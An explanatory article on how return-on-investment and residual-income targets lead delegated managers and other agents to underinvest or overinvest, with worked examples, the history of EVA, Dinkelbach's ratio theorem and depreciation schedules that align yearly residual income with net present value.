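# How return and residual-income targets make delegated agents invest too little or too much

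## How investment is delegated and measured

The owners of a large company usually leave the choice of factories, machines and advertising campaigns to managers, and judge the managers by figures from the accounts. Economists call the owner the principal, the party whose goal the decisions should serve, and the manager the agent, the party who makes them. A regulator and an electricity company can also be principal and agent, as can an advertiser and the program that bids for advertising space on the advertiser's behalf.

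The principal needs a figure for rewarding or instructing the agent. When that figure is a measurable substitute for the principal's real goal, it is a proxy objective. An agent who pursues it may reject projects the principal would want (underinvestment) or accept projects the principal would not (overinvestment). Two of the most common proxy objectives in companies are return on investment (profit divided by capital) and residual income (profit minus a charge for capital). The two measures can lead the same manager to opposite decisions on the same project.

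### Why the principal delegates, and why it cannot simply pay for value

Organisations usually delegate investment decisions to make use of knowledge that managers have and head office lacks. The economists Jensen and Meckling call knowledge specific when it is costly to transfer from one person to another, and they argue that an organisation can use such knowledge only by moving many decisions to the people who have it. *Controlling Investment Decisions* (Dutta and Reichelstein, 2000) gives the example of a new factory. A controller at head office can work out how much capacity the plant will have in each future year, allowing for a slow start and heavier maintenance later. But the manager knows better what margin each unit of capacity will earn, and the decision to build depends on that margin.

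The principal wants the manager to maximise net present value (NPV), which is the sum of a project's cash flows, each discounted to today at the cost of capital, minus the initial outlay. The cost of capital is the yearly return the principal could earn elsewhere at the same risk. At a cost of capital of 10%, a payment of 110 in a year is worth 100 today, so a project that costs 90 now and pays 110 in a year has an NPV of 10.

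When a manager decides whether to invest, NPV is a forecast that only the manager can make. If the manager's bonus is a share of forecast NPV, the manager gains by predicting 150 when 110 is likely, and the principal has nothing to check the prediction against.

Even after the cash arrives, the principal in Dutta and Reichelstein's model cannot tell how much the project earned. It sees only the division's total operating cash flow each year, which combines the project's earnings with the results of the manager's effort. Suppose the project will bring in 150 a year and hard work will add another 50. A manager who has told the principal to expect only 120 from the project can deliver the promised total of 170 with effort worth 20 instead of 50. The principal could deal with either unknown alone. If effort did not matter, a flat salary would be enough, since the manager in the model has no personal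 stake in accepting or rejecting the project. If the principal knew what the project earned, it could subtract that amount and pay for effort. With both unknown, the principal has to pay something for the manager's private information.

A factory brings in cash over many years, but the company has to assess and pay its managers every year. *Intertemporal Cost Allocation and Investment Decisions* (Rogerson, 2008) describes yearly accounting income as a simplified single-period "snapshot" that firms use both to guide investment and to evaluate the managers who invest. The proxy objectives below are all snapshots of this kind.

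Software that spends money or computing power raises the same question. A bidding program has details of each auction that the advertiser never sees, and an AI agent (software built on a learned model) may estimate better than its user whether another hour of computing would improve an answer. The advertiser or user still has to specify a measurable quantity for the software to maximise.

### The measures and their arithmetic

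The terms can be defined using the example of a machine that costs 300, lasts three years, has no scrap value and brings in 140 in cash each year after running costs. The example ignores tax. The company buying the machine raises half its money from lenders at 6% and half from shareholders who could earn 14% elsewhere, so its cost of capital is ½ × 6% + ½ × 14% = 10%. ACCA's *Divisional performance management*, a guide from the accountants' professional body, warns that companies often charge their divisions only for the borrowed money, which understates the true cost of capital.

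Depreciation is the part of an outlay that accountants charge against a given year. If they spread an outlay of 300 evenly over three years, depreciation is 300 ÷ 3 = 100 a year. Book value is the part they have not yet charged, so after one year it is 300 − 100 = 200. Profit is the year's income minus its costs, including depreciation, so income of 140 before depreciation leaves a profit of 140 − 100 = 40.

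Return on investment (ROI) is profit divided by the capital used, normally at book value. In the machine's first year, ROI is 40 ÷ 300 = 13.3%. Residual income (RI) is profit minus a capital charge, which is book value multiplied by a rate, normally the cost of capital. At a rate of 10%, the first-year charge is 10% × 300 = 30, so RI is 40 − 30 = 10. The figures over the machine's life are as follows.

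| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash received | 140 | 140 | 140 |
| Depreciation | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Profit | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Book value at start of year | 300 | 200 | 100 |
| ROI | 13.3% | 20% | 40% |
| Capital charge | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| RI | 10 | 20 | 30 |

The machine's NPV is 140/1.1 + 140/1.1² + 140/1.1³ − 300 = 48.2. Its three residual incomes, discounted at the same rate, also total 10/1.1 + 20/1.1² + 30/1.1³ = 48.2. This equality is the main theoretical attraction of RI. A manager who looks at single years may still go wrong, because both the rate of return and RI rise as depreciation shrinks the book value while the cash flow stays the same.

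Real divisions leave more room for argument about what to count. In one of ACCA's examples, a division has a profit of 106 after deducting only the costs its manager controls. Its profit is 35 after also deducting the cost of a marketing campaign that head office ordered and a share of head office's overheads. In another, a division that bought new machinery during the year has an ROI of 13.7% on its year-end capital and 15.1% on the average of its opening and closing capital.

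A hurdle rate is the minimum expected return a project needs for head office to approve it. The machine's rate of return (the discount rate at which its NPV is zero) is about 18.9%, so it passes a 15% hurdle but fails a 20% one. With the 20% hurdle, the company would forgo a machine worth 48.2. A principal may still have reason to set the hurdle above the cost of capital. In Dutta and Reichelstein's model, the best hurdle rate includes what the principal must concede to the better-informed manager, and the principal gives up some marginally profitable projects to concede less.

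A performance measure is goal congruent if it leads the agent to accept every project with positive NPV and reject all others. Under such a measure, an agent offered projects with NPVs of 48, 5 and −10 accepts the first two, for a total NPV of 53. Accounting guides often use the term more loosely, for any measure that encourages decisions in the company's interest, but the strict definition makes it possible to identify exactly where a measure fails.

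### One division, one project

A division earns 200 a year on assets of 1,000, and the cost of capital is 10%. Its manager can buy equipment for 500 that will add 75 a year to profit. This example avoids depreciation by assuming that the equipment never wears out. The equipment's NPV is then 75 ÷ 0.10 − 500 = 250, so the principal wants the manager to buy it.

| | Division before | Project | Division after |
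|---|---|---|---|
| Profit | 200 | 75 | 275 |
| Assets | 1,000 | 500 | 1,500 |
| ROI | 20% | 15% | 18.3% |
| Capital charge at 10% | 100 | 50 | 150 |
| RI | 100 | 25 | 125 |

The project would lower ROI from 20% to 18.3% but raise RI from 100 to 125, so a manager whose bonus depends on ROI has a reason to refuse it, and one whose bonus depends on RI has a reason to accept it. The extra RI of 25 a year, received forever and discounted at 10%, is worth 250, which equals the project's NPV.

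Biddle, Bowen and Wallace, in *Evidence on EVA®*, rewrite RI as the spread between the return and the cost of capital, multiplied by capital, which makes it easy to see why RI and ROI disagree. Before the purchase, RI is (20% − 10%) × 1,000 = 100, and afterwards it is (18.3% − 10%) × 1,500 = 125. RI rises because the division earns the narrower spread on 50% more capital, while ROI reflects only the narrower spread. ROI misleads here because the project's 15% return is above the cost of capital but below the division's existing 20%.

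Accounting students meet this case early. LibreTexts' *Using Residual Income (RI) to Evaluate Performance* uses the same percentages with an investment of 70,000. ROI falls from 20% to 17.9% while RI rises from 10,000 to 13,500, and the textbook predicts that a manager evaluated on ROI will probably turn the project down. This follows from the arithmetic only if the manager cares about little besides the measure and nobody at head office intervenes, and whether real managers behave this way is an empirical question.

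Organisations still use ROI partly because it lets them compare divisions of different sizes. A division that earns 11% on assets of 10,000 has an RI of 1,100 − 1,000 = 100, the same as the division above before its purchase, though it uses ten times the capital. LibreTexts therefore recommends judging managers by the growth of their RI, and adds that most organisations that use RI also use ROI. Jensen and Meckling (1999), in *Specific Knowledge And Divisional Performance Measurement*, expect rate-of-return measures to work well where unit managers have little influence over new investment, and favour a form of residual income where managers make major investment decisions themselves. On that view, the problem in the example arises because a manager judged on ROI can also change the assets used to calculate it.

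### From merchants' interest to EVA

The idea behind RI is much older than its name. Magni (2008), in *Splitting Up Value*, a review of the theory, quotes Robert Hamilton's *An Introduction to Merchandize* of 1777. If a trade earned less than the trader's capital would have yielded at common interest, Hamilton wrote, the trader "may properly account it a losing one". In *Principles of Economics* (1890), Marshall subtracted interest on a businessman's capital from his profits and called the remainder his "earnings of undertaking or management". According to Magni, the accounting theorist Gabriel Preinreich had stated by 1938 that an asset is worth its book value plus its discounted excess profits.

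Companies adopted ROI first. The CFO's *How Sloan built cars and value at General Motors* (1999) reprints and comments on a passage from the memoirs of Alfred Sloan, the former head of General Motors. Sloan writes that ROI began to influence the company's finance committee in 1917, and that du Pont's managers had used it earlier. He saw it as the key to decentralisation, because head office could safely leave operations to the people in charge of them if it could review and judge the results. Donaldson Brown, who came to General Motors from du Pont, split ROI into profit margin and turnover of capital, so that head office could trace a poor return to its source. With sales of 2,000, the division in the example would have a margin of 200/2,000 = 10% and a turnover of 2,000/1,000 = 2, giving an ROI of 10% × 2 = 20%.

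Brown wrote in 1924 that management should seek the highest return consistent with attainable volume, rather than the highest possible return, and that each increment of volume should bring a profit at least equal to the cost of the additional capital. RI applies essentially the same test. Yet for a number of years General Motors ranked its divisions by rate of return. The CFO's commentary identifies this ranking as the system's flaw, because it could lead a division to decline investments that would earn more than the cost of capital. Johnson (1978), in a study of the company's controls in the 1920s, discusses the related allegation that division managers were reluctant to make constructive decisions that might limit their short-run return.

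General Electric coined the term "residual income" in the 1950s. According to Magni, David Solomons was the first to use it in print, in his 1965 book on divisional performance, and he credited the company. By then or soon after, it was common to judge divisions by their financial results. Merchant and Bruns, in *Measurements to Cure Management Myopia*, cite a survey of 620 medium to large corporations in which more than 95% had at least one profit centre (a unit whose manager answers for profit) or investment centre (a unit whose manager answers for both profit and the capital used to earn it).

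RI became widely known only under a new name, economic value added (EVA). The consulting firm Stern Stewart introduced EVA in the late 1980s as a trademarked version of RI calculated from adjusted accounts. A typical adjustment treats advertising or research as an investment instead of an immediate cost. Suppose the division above had spent 30 on advertising at the start of the year, and its accountants had deducted all of it to reach the profit of 200. If they spread the 30 over three years instead, the charge is 10, profit becomes 220 and capital 1,030, so EVA is 220 − 103 = 117, compared with an RI of 100. Under EVA, the manager therefore has less to gain from cutting the advertising.

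*Fortune* magazine put EVA on its cover in 1993. Biddle and colleagues report more than 300 client adoptions, including Coca-Cola and Siemens, and Stanford Graduate School of Business (2002) cites estimates that around 200 of the Fortune 1000 companies were using EVA or a similar value-based measure. Stern Stewart developed over 160 adjustments, but clients generally used only a few. Among the large American firms that Biddle and colleagues examined for 1988 to 1997, median EVA differed little from median RI. The two measures could still differ widely in individual firms, and an adjustment that barely changes the total may still change what a manager gains from one decision. For most questions about which projects a manager accepts, though, EVA can be treated as RI.

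The formal case for the measure came after much of its marketing. In *Intertemporal Cost Allocation and Managerial Investment Incentives*, Rogerson (1997) proved that, in his model, only one way of allocating an investment's cost over time always leads the manager to invest the efficient amount, and that the resulting income measure is a form of residual income. According to *Residual income past and future* (1998), perhaps the major problem in the academic debate of the 1960s and 1970s was how to make a single period's residual income agree with the net present value of a whole project.

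## Theory: what an agent judged on a ratio accepts and rejects

The equipment the manager refused in the earlier example returned 15%, more than the 10% cost of capital but less than the division's own 20%. A manager judged on ROI compares a project only with the division's own return, so the same measure can lead to underinvestment in one division and overinvestment in another. The examples below assume that the manager cares only about the measure, that profits stay the same every year and that assets never wear out, so there is no depreciation.

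### The average-return rule

Suppose a division earns profit P on assets A, and a project would add profit p and assets k. The project raises ROI if (P + p)/(A + k) > P/A. Multiplying both sides by A(A + k) and cancelling PA gives pA > Pk, or p/k > P/A. So ROI rises only if the project's return exceeds the division's current average return. This condition doesn't depend on the cost of capital, r. RI changes by p − rk, so it rises whenever p/k > r, whatever the division's current return.

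A manager judged on ROI therefore makes the wrong decision on every project whose return lies between the division's average and the cost of capital. The manager rejects these projects if the division earns more than the cost of capital and accepts them if it earns less, in both cases against the principal's wishes. ROI and RI lead to the same decisions only if the division earns exactly the cost of capital.

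Textbook examples give less attention to the weak division than to the strong one. Suppose the weak division earns 50 on assets of 1,000, and its manager can spend 300 on a project that will add 21 a year.

| | Division before | Project | Division after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit | 50 | 21 | 71 |
| Assets | 1,000 | 300 | 1,300 |
| ROI | 5% | 7% | 5.5% |
| Capital charge at 10% | 100 | 30 | 130 |
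| RI | −50 | −9 | −59 |

The project raises the manager's ROI from 5% to 5.5%, but its NPV to the principal is 21 ÷ 0.10 − 300 = −90. Even a project that loses money can raise ROI. A division that loses 100 on assets of 1,000 can raise its ROI from −10% to −9.2% by adding a project that loses 10 a year on 200. An owner with one strong and one weak division could therefore see the weak one accept a project returning 7% while the strong one rejects a project returning 15%.

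Managers can also change ROI by selling assets. Suppose the strong division's profit of 200 on assets of 1,000 comes from three product lines: one earns 40% on 200, another 20% on 300, and the last 12% on 500. The manager can sell any line at book value and hand the money back to head office.

| Lines kept | Assets | Profit | ROI | RI at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 1,000 | 200 | 20% | 100 |
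| 40% and 20% | 500 | 140 | 28% | 90 |
| 40% only | 200 | 80 | 40% | 60 |

The manager can double ROI by selling two lines, even though every line earns more than the cost of capital. Selling the 12% line raises the average from 20% to 28%. The 20% line is then below average, so selling it too raises ROI to 40%. In the weak division, ROI gives the manager a reason to keep assets that should be sold. If 300 of its assets earn 21 a year, selling them at book value would raise RI from −50 to −41 but cut ROI from 5% to 4.1%, so a manager judged on ROI keeps them.

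Because accepting a project changes the average, the order in which projects arrive can also matter. Suppose the strong division is offered two projects, one earning 30% on 500 and the other 22% on 500. If the 22% project comes first, the manager accepts it, ROI rises to 20.7%, and the manager then accepts the 30% project. If the 30% project comes first, ROI rises to 23.3%, and the manager rejects the 22% project. Under RI, the manager accepts both in either order.

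A familiar textbook comparison adds a third measure, earnings after interest. Balachandran (2006), in *How Does Residual Income Affect Investment?*, traces it to Solomons's 1965 book. Suppose, for illustration, that a manager can take any of three projects, each costing 100, with returns of 18%, 12% and 7%. The cost of capital is 10%, and the company pays 5% interest on its debt. A manager paid on earnings takes all three projects, because each returns more than the interest rate. A manager paid on RI takes the two that return more than the cost of capital. A manager paid on ROI takes only the 18% project, because adding the 12% one would reduce the average return to 15%.

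This ranks investment highest under earnings and lowest under ROI, but the ranking can fail if the firm already has assets. Balachandran adds in a footnote that the choice under ROI is then unclear, because it depends on the return and size of the earlier investments. By the average-return rule, a division that already earns 20% on 1,000 rejects all three projects under ROI, which fits the ranking. One that earns 5% on 1,000 accepts all three and finishes at 6.7%, so it invests more under ROI than it would under RI. Anyone who predicts that a company will invest more after it switches from ROI to RI is assuming that its divisions earn more than the cost of capital.

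### Choosing the scale of an investment

Often the manager has to decide how much to invest, and the three measures then lead to three different amounts. Suppose a manager can open one plant, which with capital K will earn a yearly profit of 40√K − 3,000 before interest. The square root represents diminishing returns, since quadrupling the capital only doubles 40√K. The 3,000 is a fixed yearly cost that the company bears only if the plant opens. The cost of capital is again 10%, and the company can borrow the money at 5%.

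Yearly profit is 40√K, and its derivative, 20/√K, is the profit added by one more unit of capital. This marginal return falls as the plant grows, and the performance measure determines the size at which the manager stops investing.

Under RI, the manager maximises 40√K − 3,000 − 0.10K. The derivative is zero when

20/√K = 0.10,

so √K = 200 and K = 40,000. The manager expands until the last unit of capital earns exactly its cost.

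Under earnings after interest, the manager maximises 40√K − 3,000 − 0.05K, and the condition becomes

20/√K = 0.05,

so √K = 400 and K = 160,000. Balachandran quotes an explanation from a 1997 study by Wallace: accountants deduct interest on debt from earnings but deduct nothing for the money that shareholders provide, so any project that earns more than the interest raises earnings. The 5% loan is available only because the shareholders bear most of the risk, and the 10% includes what they could earn by bearing that risk elsewhere.

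Under ROI, the manager maximises (40√K − 3,000)/K. Setting the derivative of this ratio to zero gives

20/√K = (40√K − 3,000)/K.

The left side is the marginal return and the right side is the average return, so the manager stops investing when another unit of capital would earn less than the average. Multiplying by K gives 20√K = 40√K − 3,000, so √K = 150 and K = 22,500.

| Measure maximised | K | Profit before interest | ROI | Earnings after 5% interest | RI at 10% |
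|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROI | 22,500 | 3,000 | 13.3% | 1,875 | 750 |
| RI | 40,000 | 5,000 | 12.5% | 3,000 | 1,000 |
| Earnings after interest | 160,000 | 13,000 | 8.1% | 5,000 | −3,000 |

Each manager has the highest figure in the column for the measure that determines their pay. Since the profits go on forever, NPV is RI ÷ 0.10, which gives 7,500 for the manager judged on ROI, 10,000 for the one judged on RI and −30,000 for the one judged on earnings. Expanding from 22,500 to 40,000 would add 2,000 a year in profit and 1,750 in capital charges, so the manager judged on ROI forgoes 250 a year. Expanding further to 160,000 adds 8,000 in profit and 12,000 in capital charges, a loss of 4,000 a year. In this example, overinvestment under earnings reduces NPV far more than underinvestment under ROI, though other profit functions could reverse that.

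The plant size that maximises ROI depends on the fixed cost. If the fixed cost falls from 3,000 to 1,000, the size that maximises RI stays at 40,000 and the principal's best RI rises from 1,000 to 3,000. But the manager judged on ROI shrinks the plant from 22,500 to 2,500, because a plant of that size now earns 40%. RI is then 1,000 − 250 = 750, the same as before, so the principal gains nothing from a saving of 2,000 a year. With no fixed cost, ROI would be 40/√K, and the manager could always raise it by making the plant smaller.

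A change in the cost of capital, by contrast, does not affect the manager's choice. If the cost of capital were 15%, the principal would prefer no plant, because the best attainable return is 13.3% and no plant of any size would cover its capital charge. A manager who wants the highest ROI and has no better business to run would still spend 22,500 on a plant, giving an RI of 3,000 − 3,375 = −375.

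### A ratio as a hidden capital charge

The manager judged on ROI invests as though capital cost 13.3%. If head office used RI but raised the capital charge from 10% to 13.3%, the condition would be 20/√K = 0.133, and the manager would again choose K = 22,500. This follows from a general theorem that researchers usually name after Dinkelbach. His 1967 paper, *On Nonlinear Fractional Programming*, credits the theorem to an article Jagannathan published the year before and uses it to develop a method for maximising ratios.

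Let f(x) be the profit and g(x) the capital that follow from a choice x, with g(x) always positive, and let κ* be the highest ratio f(x)/g(x) that any choice can attain. *Sharpe Ratio Optimization in Markov Decision Processes* (Ma, Liu and Xia, 2025) restates the theorem that a choice maximises f(x)/g(x) if and only if it maximises f(x) − κ*g(x). No choice has a ratio above κ*, so f(x) − κ*g(x) is never more than zero, and it equals zero exactly when the ratio is κ*. The choices that attain κ* are therefore the ones that maximise f(x) − κ*g(x), and the maximum is zero. *Algorithms for Quadratic Fractional Programming Problems* (Ibaraki, Ishii and colleagues, 1976) uses the theorem to test whether a given κ is the best ratio, which it is if and only if the maximum of f(x) − κg(x) is zero.

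The expression f(x) − κ*g(x) is residual income with a capital charge of κ*. At K = 22,500 it equals 3,000 − 13.3% × 22,500 = 0, and at 40,000 it equals 5,000 − 5,333 = −333. *Quadratic Transform for Fractional Programming in Signal Processing and Machine Learning* (2025) describes the same expression as a utility minus a penalty weighted by the ratio. So a principal who pays for ROI in effect charges for capital at the agent's best attainable return. That rate is too high when the best return exceeds the cost of capital and too low when it falls below it.

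Dutta and Reichelstein's model, described earlier, justifies a hurdle rate above the cost of capital, by a margin that depends on the manager's informational advantage. The margin implicit in ROI depends instead on the profitability of the business, and would match the justified margin only by accident. It also differs between divisions, so a company that judges them all on ROI in effect charges the most for capital where returns are highest.

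κ* is not known in advance, because it is a result of the optimisation. Ma and colleagues describe the usual method, which starts with a guessed rate, finds the best choice at that rate, and uses the ratio that choice achieves as the next rate. They prove that the ratio rises each round until it reaches the best one. For the plant, a charge of 10% gives K = 40,000 and a return of 12.5%. A charge of 12.5% then gives K = 25,600 and a return of 13.28%, and a charge of 13.28% gives K of about 22,680 and a return of 13.33%.

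A company could carry out this procedure by accident if head office used RI but reset the capital charge each year to the division's latest ROI, perhaps believing that a division should at least match its own record. If the manager can adjust the size of the plant each year, the plant's true RI, calculated at 10%, falls from 1,000 to 840 and then to 756. After two resets, the company invests almost exactly what it would have under ROI, although it still calls its measure RI.

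The theorem has three conditions that matter in practice. First, capital must be positive. A business whose customers pay well in advance can have negative capital. On capital of −50, a profit of 20 gives an ROI of −40% and a profit of 40 gives −80%, so the better result looks worse. Ma and colleagues show that when the denominator is always negative, maximising the ratio means minimising f(x) − κ*g(x). Second, the agent must be judged on a single ratio. *Quadratic Transform for Fractional Programming in Signal Processing and Machine Learning* points out that, for a sum of several ratios, giving each one its own charge and updating the charges in the same way generally solves a different problem. Third, the agent must be maximising the ratio. A floor or ceiling on a ratio, such as a return-on-spend target for an advertising program or a limit on a utility's return, creates different incentives.

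### When a ratio is the right objective

Ratios are sometimes reasonable objectives. In *Fractional Programming*, a survey of methods for optimising ratios, Frenk and Schaible (2004) list profit per unit of capital among the standard objectives in allocating resources, and cost per unit of time among those in planning routes, inventories and maintenance. They also report that researchers in facility location prefer a rate of return to NPV in certain situations. The plant example can be changed to produce such a situation.

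So far the company could raise any amount of capital at 10% and had one plant to build. Suppose instead that it has 360,000, cannot raise more, and has more identical sites than it can afford to use. With 40,000 in each plant, it can open nine, for a total profit of 9 × 5,000 = 45,000 and an RI of 45,000 − 36,000 = 9,000. With 22,500 in each, it can open sixteen, for a total profit of 16 × 3,000 = 48,000 and an RI of 12,000. The smaller size, which maximises ROI, is now better for the principal. This reversal follows from Dinkelbach's equivalence, because money withdrawn from one plant could open another that earns 13.3%, which makes 13.3% the cost of capital inside this company.

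Both the shortage of money and the supply of sites are necessary. If the company has only eight sites, plants of 40,000 use 320,000 and produce an RI of 8,000, while plants of 22,500 use 180,000 and produce 6,000. The company no longer lacks money, and the rate of 13.3% is again too high. The agent also needs a reason to spend the whole budget. One plant of 22,500 earns the same 13.3% as sixteen, so an agent told only to maximise ROI has no reason to open the other fifteen.

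Time can be the scarce resource in the same way. *Maximizing the Rate of Return*, a chapter on the mathematics of deciding when to stop, considers an agent who repeats a task many times under the same stopping rule. The agent's overall rate is its total return divided by its total time. If the rounds are independent, then by the law of large numbers this rate approaches the expected return of one round divided by its expected time. For example, a builder can sell each house four months after starting it for a profit of 40, or wait two more months for a profit of 50. If the builder can start a new house after every sale, selling early earns 240 over two years from six houses, while waiting earns 200 from four.

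The chapter proves that Dinkelbach's equivalence for capital also holds for time. The best rule maximises return minus λ times the time taken, where λ is the best attainable rate (the chapter calls it the "shadow" cost of time). For the builder λ is 10 a month, so waiting costs 20 and brings in only 10. A builder with a single plot and nothing else to do would be right to wait. In the chapter's version, offers arrive at random, and the seller should accept the first one that covers the construction cost plus the building time valued at λ.

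*Fast and Accurate Repeated Decision Making* (Cesa-Bianchi, Cesari and colleagues, 2020) applies this reasoning to an agent that has to investigate each opportunity before deciding on it. In its example, an online advertising company tests a stream of innovations, each with a positive or negative true value that the company never sees. The company can take as many noisy observations of that value as it likes. It then either accepts the innovation and receives its value, or rejects it and receives nothing. Performance is the expected total value of the accepted innovations divided by the expected total number of observations.

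Suppose, adapting a case from their paper, that an innovation is worth 0.1 or −0.1 with equal probability, and that each observation is either 1 or −1, with an average equal to the true value. Telling good from bad with reasonable confidence takes around 1/0.1² = 100 observations. Even if such a test never erred, it would gain only 0.05 per innovation on average, or 0.0005 per observation. A company that takes a single observation and accepts if it is positive will accept 55% of the good innovations and 45% of the bad ones. It gains 0.5 × 0.1 × (0.55 − 0.45) = 0.005 per observation, ten times as much. With 10,000 observations and enough innovations to test, the quick rule yields about 50 and the careful one at most 5. But if the company has only one innovation to assess and observations are cheap, the careful test is worth up to 0.05 and the quick rule only 0.005, even though the quick rule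 still gains more per observation.

Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues show that it makes little difference whether the number of innovations or the number of observations is fixed, because the value per observation under a given rule approaches the same ratio as either number grows. But they assume that the innovations are independent draws from one unchanging distribution, and that the company can always move on to the next. They consider this reasonable when past decisions do not affect later innovations, and when a product can improve in many separate directions that each add about the same value. Much corporate investment fits these assumptions badly, because a company usually builds on its best sites first and a new plant may take customers from the previous one.

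They also warn against averaging the ratios of individual decisions. Suppose an innovation is equally likely to be worth 1, 0 or −1. A test identifies a value of 1 or −1 after 10 observations but runs to its limit of 1,000 when the value is 0. The average of the three ratios is (1/10 + 0 + 0)/3 = 0.033. Across the three cases, though, the company gains 1 from 1,020 observations, or about 0.001 per observation. The average of ratios does not reflect the length of tests that find nothing, so a rule chosen to maximise it could waste most of the budget on them.

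Engineers also use ratios as objectives for machines that run indefinitely, and have found that a ratio needs to be combined with another requirement. Chen, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Control Synthesis of Markov Decision Processes for Efficiency with Surveillance Tasks*, design control rules for robots that should obtain the most reward per unit of cost, such as rubbish collected per unit of energy. They caution that a system with only this objective may maximise its efficiency "by doing useless things". A cleaning robot might stay in the one corridor where rubbish is easiest to reach. They therefore also require the robot to keep returning to specified places for as long as it runs. Their method combines the most efficient control rule with a small share of another rule that visits every specified place. The share is small enough to keep the loss of efficiency within a limit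 the designer chooses.

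## Theory: when residual income leads to the right projects

The examples in the previous section used assets that never wear out. With such assets, a manager judged on residual income chose correctly whenever the company could raise as much capital as it wanted. Most assets do wear out, though, and accountants have to spread their cost over several years. Any complete depreciation schedule gives the right total over a project's life, but the schedule also determines how much of that total falls in each year, and a manager may care about some years more than others.

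### The present-value identity

Let Cₜ be the cash a project brings in during year t, Bₜ its book value at the end of that year and r the cost of capital. Depreciation is the fall in book value, Bₜ₋₁ − Bₜ, so residual income is

RIₜ = Cₜ − (Bₜ₋₁ − Bₜ) − rBₜ₋₁ = Cₜ + Bₜ − (1 + r)Bₜ₋₁.

Discounting to today means dividing by (1 + r)ᵗ. The last term then becomes −Bₜ₋₁/(1 + r)ᵗ⁻¹, and the previous year's discounted RI contains the same amount with a plus sign. In the sum over all n years these pairs cancel, leaving

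discounted RI = discounted cash − B₀ + Bₙ/(1 + r)ⁿ.

If B₀ equals the outlay and the asset's final book value is zero, the right-hand side is the NPV, whatever path the book values take in between.

Accountants often name this identity after Preinreich and Lücke. Cwynar (2008), in *Goal-Congruence of Various Versions of Residual Income*, credits Preinreich with stating it first, in the 1930s. Lücke published a German article on it in 1955. A similar cancellation explains why some kinds of reward shaping (adding intermediate rewards to a learning agent's objective) don't change the agent's best policy.

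The identity holds only if every change in book value passes through profit. If a company writes 300 off an asset directly against its reserves, the 300 never reduces profit, and discounted RI exceeds the NPV. The capital charge must also be calculated at the discount rate.

### One project under two depreciation schedules

Consider a machine that costs 1,000 and brings in 420 a year for three years, when the cost of capital is 10%. Its NPV is 420/1.1 + 420/1.1² + 420/1.1³ − 1,000 = 44.5. The following figures use straight-line depreciation, which spreads the cost evenly over the three years.

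| Straight-line | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening book value | 1,000 | 666.7 | 333.3 |
| Depreciation | 333.3 | 333.3 | 333.3 |
| Profit | 86.7 | 86.7 | 86.7 |
| Capital charge | 100 | 66.7 | 33.3 |
| RI | −13.3 | 20.0 | 53.3 |
| ROI on opening book value | 8.7% | 13.0% | 26.0% |

The three residual incomes, discounted, are −12.1, 16.5 and 40.1, which add up to 44.5. If the accountants deducted the whole 1,000 in the first year, residual income would be −680 that year and 420 in each of the next two, and the discounted total would still be 44.5. But if the company charged its division only 5%, the interest on its debt, the reported residual incomes would have a present value of 130.

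Suppose the manager receives a fixed share of each year's RI. A manager who stays for three years and discounts at 10% accepts the machine under either schedule. One who expects to leave after a year counts only the first-year RI of −13.3 and rejects the machine.

A manager who stays but discounts more heavily than the owner may reject the machine too, although only at a discount rate above 189%. Marginal projects are much more sensitive to this rate. If the machine brought in 404 a year, its NPV would be 4.7 and its residual incomes −29.3, 4.0 and 37.3, so any manager with a discount rate above about 20% would reject it.

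The opposite mistake occurs when the cash arrives early. A project that costs 1,000 and brings in 600, 400 and 150 has an NPV of −11.3. Its straight-line RI is 166.7 in the first year, zero in the second and −216.7 in the third, so a manager who will leave within two years accepts it. Cwynar explains that managers can be less patient than owners because they may retire, resign or win promotion before a project ends, and because they can't spread their risk across many companies as shareholders can. He calls a measure "weakly" goal congruent if it satisfies only the identity, and he includes RI based on ordinary book depreciation in that class.

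As in the earlier three-year example, ROI rises as the book value shrinks. It goes from 8.7% to 26.0%, although the machine's true rate of return is 12.5%. This discourages managers from replacing old assets. Suppose that at the start of year 3 the manager can sell the machine for its book value of 333.3 and buy a better one that costs 1,000 and will bring in 480 a year for three years. ROI in year 3 would be 26.0% with the old machine and 14.7% with the new one. Straight-line RI would also be higher with the old machine, at 53.3 compared with 46.7.

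The owner would prefer the new machine. Recovering 1,000 over three years at 10% takes 402.1 a year, because 402.1/1.1 + 402.1/1.1² + 402.1/1.1³ = 1,000. The new machine therefore earns 77.9 a year more than its full cost, while the old one would earn 53.3 in its last year.

A better depreciation schedule for the original machine would make depreciation and the capital charge add up to 402.1 every year, like the equal instalments on a loan.

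| Annuity | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening book value | 1,000 | 697.9 | 365.6 |
| Depreciation | 302.1 | 332.3 | 365.6 |
| Capital charge | 100 | 69.8 | 36.6 |
| Depreciation plus capital charge | 402.1 | 402.1 | 402.1 |
| RI | 17.9 | 17.9 | 17.9 |

Under this annuity schedule, the manager gains from the machine in every year and accepts it regardless of discount rate or departure date. If the machine brought in 400 a year, RI would be −2.1 in every year and no manager would want it. The schedule also leads to the right replacement decision. Selling the old machine for 333.3 now means recording a loss of 32.2, but RI in year 3 is still 77.9 − 32.2 = 45.7 with the new machine, compared with 17.9 with the old one.

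Stern Stewart recommended this method, which it called sinking-fund depreciation, as an alternative to straight-line depreciation. In the survey *Dynamic Performance Measurement*, Dutta (2007) points out that the two methods are the same if one ignores the time value of money.

### Matching the charge to the benefits

The annuity works because the machine's cash flow is constant. For other projects, the accountants need a schedule that follows the project's pattern of cash flows. Rogerson published such a schedule in 1997, and Reichelstein, who cited Rogerson's earlier drafts, published related results the same year. As in the earlier factory example, the owner knows how a project's benefits will be spread over time but not how large they will be. The owner also doesn't know the manager's discount rate or planned departure date.

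Suppose a project costs b and brings in xₜy in year t. The owner knows the pattern x₁, x₂, ..., xₙ, but only the manager knows the scale y. Let S be the discounted sum of the pattern, x₁/(1 + r) + ... + xₙ/(1 + r)ⁿ, so that NPV = yS − b. Rogerson's relative-benefit rule sets the total charge for year t, depreciation plus capital charge, at b × xₜ/S. Residual income is then

RIₜ = xₜy − b × xₜ/S = (xₜ/S)(yS − b) = (xₜ/S) × NPV.

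Every year's RI is a positive multiple of the NPV. The owner can calculate the charges without knowing y, because they depend only on the cost and the pattern. The charges have a present value of b. Dutta and Reichelstein note that any set of charges with this property corresponds to exactly one ordinary depreciation schedule, whose undiscounted total is b.

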